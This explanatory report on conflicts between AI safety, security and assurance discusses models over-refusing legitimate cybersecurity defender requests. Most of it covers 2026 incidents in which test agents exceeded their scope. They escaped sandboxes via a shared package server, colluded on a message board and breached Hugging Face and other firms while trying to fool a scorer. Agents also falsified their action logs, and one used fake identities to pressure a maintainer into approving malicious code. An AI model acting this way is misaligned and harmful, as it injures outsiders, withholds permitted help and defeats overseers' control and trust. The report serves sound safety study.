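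To test their method, Duddu and colleagues predicted two effects that nobody had studied and ran experiments on US census records. In one, they trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 while treating racial groups and the sexes alike. This training raised one racial group's rate of favourable predictions from 47 to 94 per cent of the other's. As predicted, an attacker who saw the model's outputs also reconstructed people's records less accurately. But the model's accuracy fell from 84 to 78 per cent, and the confidentiality benefit disappeared when records had 20 or more attributes instead of ten.

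The other experiment concerned explanations, which reviewers can use to check whether a model relies on the right attributes. An attacker used them to try to work out whether women made up half or a tenth of the people in the training data. With 15 attributes per record, the best of three attacks was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. With 35 attributes, success rates fell to between 50 and 60 per cent. So publishing explanations may be less risky for some models than for others.

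Some side effects are helpful. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when training examples were few, especially for handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra data. Duddu and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce conflicts, including using more varied training data, balancing classes better and removing redundant attributes. These are easier to try than a new defence.

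Their explanation rests on correlations, mostly in classifiers, so a team should treat it as a guide to what it needs to test. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for such tests, points out that two defences may weaken each other when combined, but a single defence can also raise a risk that nobody was trying to address. A team that only checks whether its defences work together will miss the second problem. *Amulet* also notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind these interactions.

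### Refusals that block defenders

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, partly so that criminals can't use them to break into computers. But people who defend computers have to discuss the same attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them, a figure that includes vague or evasive answers.

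The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer before an attacker finds them. They refused 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, 22.7 per cent of requests to look for vulnerabilities, and no requests to analyse activity logs. The rate also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent. All three date from 2024, and current models may behave quite differently.

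The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest. But the published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, and that these accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so the words alone would not explain most refusals. Campbell and colleagues also found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than a list of keywords did. They attribute this to models learning to avoid a broad range of topics close to harmful ones, which includes much defensive work.

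Students who said they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often, at 21.8 per cent of the time against 11.6 per cent. These students may have asked for riskier things, so the researchers removed the statements of permission and left the tasks the same. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They also report that the models refused half of the requests that combined a statement of permission with attack-related words but, judging by the percentages, there were only about ten of these.

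There is good reason for a model to give claims of permission little weight, since an attacker can type them too, but less reason for it to treat them as evidence of malicious intent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, where false ones are common.

Even a modest rate of wrong refusals can affect many people, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests about computer security, 100 of them from attackers. If it refuses 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and 12.2 per cent of the rest, it stops 90 harmful requests and about 12,200 legitimate ones. That trade-off could still be worthwhile if each harmful request would do great damage. But some attackers will rephrase their request or switch to a model without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the model their employer has approved.

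For defenders, a wrong refusal is a failure of availability. It matters most during an attack, when there is little time to rephrase a request. An AI agent that defends a network by itself may handle a refusal worse than a person would, because it may not try another wording. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job. Stating in the agent's standing instructions that it has permission to analyse attacks may make the problem worse.

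Developers could verify defenders before the conversation starts and relax refusals for their accounts, rather than rely on what users say about themselves. This tiered access would let a hospital's security staff analyse a malicious program without giving every user the same help. But the threat model would then have to include stolen accounts and dishonest employees. The developer would also have to measure wrong refusals separately for each tier. Many safety tests can't measure them because they contain only harmful requests and count every refusal as a success.

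### Insecure code and model alignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising interaction, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, describes. They took language models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a small, specialised set of examples in which an assistant responded with code containing security vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba.

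Two controls help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the examples presented as educational did not change either, so the context in which the assistant supplied the vulnerable code must have mattered. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to give people bad code without a good reason learns something more general about how to treat people. The controls fit this explanation but do not prove it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of the alignment that earlier training had produced.

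The experiment matters to safety and security teams for different reasons. A safety team might approve a model, and a software team might then fine-tune it on company code without realising that this could change its answers to customers. If the software team tested only the code, it might find the vulnerabilities but would miss the changed answers. A security team has to consider that an attacker who slips insecure examples into the training data might damage more than the code the model writes. A few bad examples might not be enough to cause this, though, and the effect was stronger in some models than in others.

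Defenders need models that understand vulnerable code. The educational control suggests that developers can train a model on such code without the wider damage if the examples make clear why the code is there. They would still have to test the finished model on questions unrelated to programming, because that is where the harmful answers appeared.

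## Which property failed when AI agents attacked real systems during tests in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. Safety, security and assurance all failed in OpenAI's case. Its agents knowingly went beyond their task, the barriers around them failed, and the company kept trusting those barriers after it had seen agents get past them. Anthropic's breaches began with a failure of assurance, because the company told its models that they had no internet access without making sure this was true. Its models then behaved quite differently from one another.

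### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts other people's AI models and datasets. The OpenAI agents that attacked it were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

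The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from a server inside its network. All of them shared this server, and it became both their meeting place and their way out. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

- 12 May: An agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own.
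- 26 May: Agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- 4 to 6 July: The agents' traffic overloaded the server. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the routes they had used.
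- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server and started a new message board.
- 10 to 13 July: Agents found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and used them, along with weaknesses in the company's systems, to break in. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own systems.

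METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual filters.

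### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks were of this kind, and that they made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags directly, without using the weaknesses they were supposed to exploit. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify any flag obtained this way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone, by submitting the flags they had generated.

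METR and OpenAI infer the agents' beliefs and motives from their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. Their accounts of the motive differ slightly. OpenAI reports that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts, so most had both motives. About 60 per cent seemed mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent in the solutions or past attempts.

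These figures are rough. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis and did not check this classification in detail. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in their work but could not rule them out. OpenAI also chose which dates METR could investigate and could redact non-public information. The number of agents on the board is better established, because METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them.

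Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. It could still have broken rules deliberately. METR found that agents often recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some hesitated on ethical grounds, but this very rarely changed what they did.

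### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest breaches dated from April. When Anthropic reached two of the organisations in late July, neither had noticed the intrusions.

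All six runs used test environments from an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to find a hidden flag by breaking into another machine. But the machines were connected to the internet because the two companies had misunderstood each other. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual filters were off.

| Model | What it attacked | Did it recognise that the target was real? | What it did next |
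|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Yes, in all four runs | Continued; it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Any computer that installed a malicious package it had uploaded to a public software registry; 15 real systems ran the package | It considered the possibility but decided that it was in a simulation | Continued; it used credentials stolen from a security company to go further |
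| An internal research model (one run) | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Yes, but late in the run | Stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Anthropic thinks that a human participant would probably have realised the internet was real, given how much trouble the model had to go to before it could publish anything.

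Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. The company has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells models, not test environments. But the models had been told something false, which partly supports the diagnosis.

### The case for a failure of model alignment

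Model alignment is the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. OpenAI intended its agents to attack only the programs in their tasks, but they attacked much else. The company at least partly accepts that alignment failed, describing the models' actions in its summary of the incident as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

This diagnosis explains why the agents tried to get out, which a weak network doesn't explain. OpenAI searched the records of earlier training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour by mistake. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding computers and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common over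 one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Anthropic's three cases also suggest that a model's training matters. All three models could reach the internet and had been wrongly told that they could not, but only the newest stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, and the evidence that a target was real may have been clearer in some than in others.

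Misalignment explains less about the Mythos 5 case. The model roughly followed its instructions, but it had wrongly judged that its environment was simulated. A better-aligned model might have made that judgement more carefully, but even a very careful model can cause harm if its developers misinform it about its environment. Misalignment also doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let a run continue after they had seen agents using the server as a message board.

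The implied remedy is better training. OpenAI plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently during training and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. But much of this behaviour is hard to separate from what developers want. OpenAI points out that persistence is valuable in difficult work and that users sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

Better training would also have to work extremely well. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and harness that customers' coding agents have, and their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. If this reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. They would have made a much weaker group and might never have found one another, but in the actual attack one agent found working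 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

A developer also runs such tests partly to find out how a new model behaves, so it can't rely on the model behaving well to make the test safe.

### The case for a failure of security

The argument that security failed starts with how the agents reached the internet. Anthropic's models could reach it without breaking through any barrier. OpenAI's agents did have to break through, but the company had given thousands of them access to one server, many with the same login. According to METR, the server's software was not designed to stop its users from communicating.

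The barriers were not independent either. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent when it tried to reach the internet directly, so the agent went through the package server instead. As with the hospital's two filters, a second barrier adds little if an attacker can bypass both the same way.

The message board made this worse because it let other agents use what one had discovered. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share soon rose above 90 per cent. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An estimate of the danger that treats thousands of runs as separate attempts would not account for this cooperation.

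Hugging Face had its own security failures, since the agents exploited weaknesses in its systems. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own computers, which is the case Gekker and colleagues wanted the field to prepare for.

Many of the remedies are familiar, such as giving each agent its own credentials, cutting off every network route it doesn't need, and assuming it may take control of any server it can reach. But installing the latest updates would not have been enough, because the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. Containing the agents required a design that limited the damage from unknown flaws. OpenAI closed the known routes when it rebuilt the server, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the new one went online.

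A security failure explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to, and it does not account for misbehaviour that needs no escape. The agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified entries, all small trials of the method, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. In a perfect sandbox, the falsification would have harmed no outsider, but it might have led OpenAI to draw false conclusions from its own test.

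### The case for a failure of assurance

Both companies justified switching off the filters with the claim that an agent in the test could not reach the internet. Neither had adequate grounds for that claim.

Anthropic's case is simpler. The company and its partner both believed that the machines were offline, and Anthropic concedes that a careful check of every route to the internet before the tests could have revealed the mistake. Trying to open a website from one of the affected machines would have shown within seconds that it was online. Watching the models' behaviour was a poor substitute, because only about one run in 23,500 led to a breach. A reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding no breaches.

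OpenAI had evidence that its claim was false. Agents reached the internet in May, used the server as a message board in June and took control of it before the outage in July. OpenAI's staff knew something about each of these defeaters, or reasons to doubt the claim, before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

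The July repair shows how a team can answer a defeater too narrowly. Responders had good reason to think they had closed the routes the agents used. But to resume the tests, OpenAI needed grounds for the much broader claim that agents this capable would not find another route. Engineers at the plant that Triton attacked made a similar mistake after the plant's first shutdown.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI reports that when the leaders in charge of incident response dealt with the outage a week later, they did not know about the board or did not see its significance.

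This diagnosis fits both companies best, because it explains why they ran these tests without filters and why Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for up to three months. But it does not address the agents' motives. The on-call staff in June had the evidence and still judged that the run could continue, so more evidence would have helped only if somebody had been obliged to act on it.

The remedy is to demand a safety case before the test begins. For ExploitGym, it would have to cover the sandbox and the package server as well as the model. It would also have to assume that a capable agent with its filters off could spend several days on an impossible task. Engineers could then let an agent try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, with no physical connection to the internet, before relying on it in a full test.

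According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should also ask whether particular training runs caused the agents' behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. METR's own investigation did not cover these questions, so the account of how training encouraged the agents and the estimates of how well better safeguards would have worked come from OpenAI alone.

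### How the safety and security communities disagreed

The public dispute was mostly about whether safety or security had failed, and few people explicitly argued that assurance had. In an essay for their online publication, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how the safety and security communities interpreted the same incidents.

Many AI safety researchers saw a crisis of model alignment. They expect the problem to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and more capable agents to do more damage when they escape. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

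Security practitioners mostly saw the incidents as the result of companies neglecting basic precautions, not as evidence that AI had reached a new level of hacking ability. Much of the wider technology industry agreed and blamed the companies.

Safety researchers and security engineers disagree less about what happened in July than about future agents. A safety researcher can accept that a better sandbox would have stopped these agents and still doubt that developers can keep building sandboxes good enough for later ones. The agents got past the rebuilt server quickly, which supports that worry. Security engineers can accept that the agents misbehaved but still think it unwise to depend on good behaviour. They can point out that the rebuilt server was still a shared route out of the sandbox, and that Anthropic's models did not need to find a flaw.

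Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between the two. They agree with the security side that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they do not think old security methods will be enough for future agents. They want more investment in AI control, meaning measures outside the model that stop it from doing harm. They think an extra dollar spent on control would achieve more than one spent on model alignment. Neither control nor alignment helps against people who deliberately use AI to attack, so they also want stronger defences for potential victims. They would make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

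Their position fits the July events well, since better control could have stopped both companies' agents whatever the agents' motives. It is less clear that control will stay ahead. One of its main tools is a second model that reads an agent's chain of thought, which works only while agents write down what they are doing. The evidence on this is encouraging for now. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but they did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought. If the safety researchers are right about covert reasoning, reading chains of thought will become less effective, and developers will depend more on model alignment and physical isolation.

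Narayanan and Kapoor also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, so that companies adopt known methods of control. This proposal comes closest to the view that assurance failed, because OpenAI's problem in June was partly that nobody was required to stop the test.

Under this kind of liability, OpenAI would be responsible for what its agents did, whatever anyone intended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reports.

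The dispute has continued into the autumn. In *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (TIME, 20 October), Booth (2026) presents it as a clash over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review first found signs of trouble. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its partners' environments more rigorously. According to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident monitor, Anthropic also temporarily halted training and made organisational changes. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet, but OpenAI's agents ignored the limits in their instructions.

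OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. Its longer-term plan draws on all three diagnoses:

- For security, it is putting high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network isolation and removing every direct or indirect route from them to the live internet.
- For model alignment, it is extending its training against misaligned behaviour and will test models that it uses only internally.
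- For assurance, it is building tools that use its own models to attack its sandboxes regularly, so that it finds out when a barrier no longer holds.
- To act on warnings faster, it is defining who may pause a test and which events they must report.

OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of chains of thought to its training runs and tests. It estimates that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now also expects on-call teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter more than getting warnings earlier, because staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

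In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also tightening permissions and network access across its research systems.

OpenAI then asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, the company's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States that depend on what a model can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026). The timing of these requirements will matter as much as their content. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a law that required evidence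 of safety only before release would not have covered it.

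## When does gathering evidence conflict with safety or security?

OpenAI and Anthropic needed evidence of what their models could do, so they ran the tests that went wrong. Gathering such evidence can harm people or give attackers a new way into a system, and evidence can lose its value when a developer acts on it. Better engineering removes some of these conflicts but takes extra work. Others remain even after the best engineering, and someone has to decide which goal matters more.

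### Tests that endanger outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much advanced models could help a criminal hacker. AISI gave its agents internet access because criminals have it. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, for the same reason OpenAI did. These conditions made the test informative but also dangerous.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened between 25 and 28 July 2026, when AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

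Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents used them. A maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI has found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

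These agents already had internet access, so they did not have to escape from a sandbox as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had made the task appear impossible within the rules, but other agents had the instructions they needed and still broke the rules.

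Testing on the live internet puts outsiders at greater risk as testers look for rarer failures. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 runs to rule out a rate of one attack in 1,000. If that is the true rate, those runs will probably cause about three attacks on outsiders.

Stopping the tests protects outsiders, but the developer also stops gathering evidence from them. After its own breaches, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", Reuters reported, and briefly paused its internal ones. Anthropic had called such tests "a critical step" a month earlier. If training continues during a pause like this, the model becomes more capable while the evidence about it gets older. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company also paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, which reduced this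 problem.

The missing evidence could have been important. In a later assessment of its breaches, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The tests that got out of control revealed this misalignment, which the safer tests had missed.

By 31 August Anthropic had allowed outside tests to resume, under conditions that it also follows itself:

- Testers run the agent in a sandbox without internet access unless the test requires it, and check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.
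- Before the real test, they ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They confirm that the agent can solve the task without leaving its scope.
- They phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false.
- A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of scope.

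AISI is making similar changes, including finer control over what an agent can reach, so that an agent could download the tools it needs but not write to strangers. Measures like these should remove most of the conflict, because testers can measure most hacking skills without putting outsiders at risk.

They can't remove all of it, because an agent may behave differently when it thinks its surroundings are simulated. In simulations modelled on its breaches, Anthropic found Mythos 5 willing to take severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When the newer models took harmful action in a replica of the Mythos 5 breach, they always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Only a live test could settle the question, but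 it would endanger people who never agreed to take part, so someone has to decide whether the answer justifies the risk. AISI used to allow internet access by default in these tests, but testers must now justify it.

### Evaluators who need deep access

Outside evaluators often see only a model's answers, so it is hard for them to tell whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment that needed more access. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the chain of thought of o3, an older OpenAI model. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed passages in which it suspected a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages.

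Evaluators may need more than the chain of thought. Anthropic found signs in the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview that it was treating the situation as a possible test in 6.5 per cent of cases where its written output did not mention this. The output mentioned a possible test in only 0.8 per cent of cases. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the model's internal activity, permission to train the model further and versions with weaker safeguards. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but its experiment supports the argument for it.

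Evaluators may also need access before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

An attacker would want everything on Apollo's list, especially a model with weaker safeguards. Each organisation with this access is another possible target. Suppose five evaluators have access to an unreleased model, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of having its access stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10 per cent.

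Attackers have already targeted METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR (2026) describes two incidents. In March a researcher put an application online with a fault that silently switched off its login check. An attacker found it and asked the AI agent inside for its API key, a code that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used the stolen key to run models, which cost about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use models heavily and partly because the developer had given METR the credits for free.

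The stolen key worked only for public models. The attackers who probed METR's systems in May possibly wanted access to more advanced models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some output from sensitive models, such as unreleased ones. An outside security researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. But METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, and a thief could do far more damage with one of those keys.

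Evaluators can also make a developer more secure. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research also found some in a similar exercise at OpenAI. Anthropic says American and British government testers have materially improved its security. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic discovered a fourth breach of a real system, from January, that its own search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

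Evaluators can limit what a thief would gain. METR (2026) lets only the researchers on an evaluation use the model or read its output, and everyone else at METR knows the model by a codename. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, and a program checks whether each request to a model is permitted. After the attacks, METR separated its public applications from its internal systems. Apollo suggests doing the most sensitive work in isolated environments but leaves their design to later research.

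Another way is to bring the evaluators to the data. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR such access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Embedding evaluators should reduce the need to copy sensitive material to another organisation. It also adds six insiders to Anthropic's threat model, although METR already does background checks on the people it hires.

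The developer may still control what evaluators can tell the public. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. Such a review can stop an evaluator from revealing a weakness that attackers could use, but the staff could also use it to remove an embarrassing finding.

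Anthropic's new terms leave less room for this. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. So far only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

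On 16 November, OpenAI signed assessment agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access pledged by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against employees' mistaken remarks, but it could also keep true ones out of the report. Apollo is allowed to tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

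Better isolation and narrower permissions can reduce the risk of theft, but they don't determine who decides what the public may read. That depends on how people weigh a company's secrets against an independent account of its risks. The companies have mostly decided this themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

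### Tests that the public can't examine

Governments also have to decide how much to reveal about their tests. Semafor reported in summer 2026 that the White House had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, but did not plan to publish the details. Under the framework, the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

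Testers have good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, perhaps by accident if the questions end up in the training data. The model would then do well on the test without being any less dangerous. Attackers might also learn from a detailed test of hacking ability which methods work, or other governments might learn what American testers fail to look for.

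AI safety advocates object that governments do not approve medicines by secret methods or test cars in secret. They argue that if nobody outside the process can examine it, the public has little reason to believe the government can evaluate the models competently.

Semafor's columnist replies that there is not much to hide yet. He compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to become safe, and says few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as safe. In his view, the tests mainly give the government early notice of what new models can do. The government could use that knowledge to attack and defend computer networks, and would want to keep it private anyway.

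His argument reasonably defends secrecy if the government only wants early notice. But the public then can't take a model's release as a sign that it passed a safety test. An official who has read the results may be justifiably confident in a model, but a hospital that wants to buy it has only the official's word. Secrecy also prevents less gaming if the developers know the framework, and two of the largest took part in the discussions. And if the methods really are immature, publishing them might let outside experts find mistakes.

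One possible compromise is for testers to publish their method but keep the questions secret, just as Alice can publish the rule for computing the authentication code on her message to Bob as long as she keeps the key secret. The public would learn which claim the testers tested, against which threat model, how many trials they ran and what counted as a failure. Testers could publish old questions after replacing them, and independent reviewers could inspect the current ones under a confidentiality agreement.

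A compromise of this kind would remove much of the conflict, but testers would still have to decide which results to release. AISI had tested 22 models under conditions of anonymity when Raconteur wrote about its work. The 1.8 million attempts to get past their safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model proved vulnerable. AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two models, so a hospital choosing a model could not learn which was the weakest. Naming the weakest would help the hospital avoid it, but would also show attackers which model to target. AISI could give the developer a few months to fix a weakness before naming the model, though hospitals already using it would not know about the danger in the meantime.

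### Evidence that a developer trains on

Evidence can lose its value even if nobody leaks it. Developers read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is cheating or planning something harmful. During training, automated graders score the model's work to decide what to reward. OpenAI keeps these graders from seeing the chain of thought, because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave those signs out.

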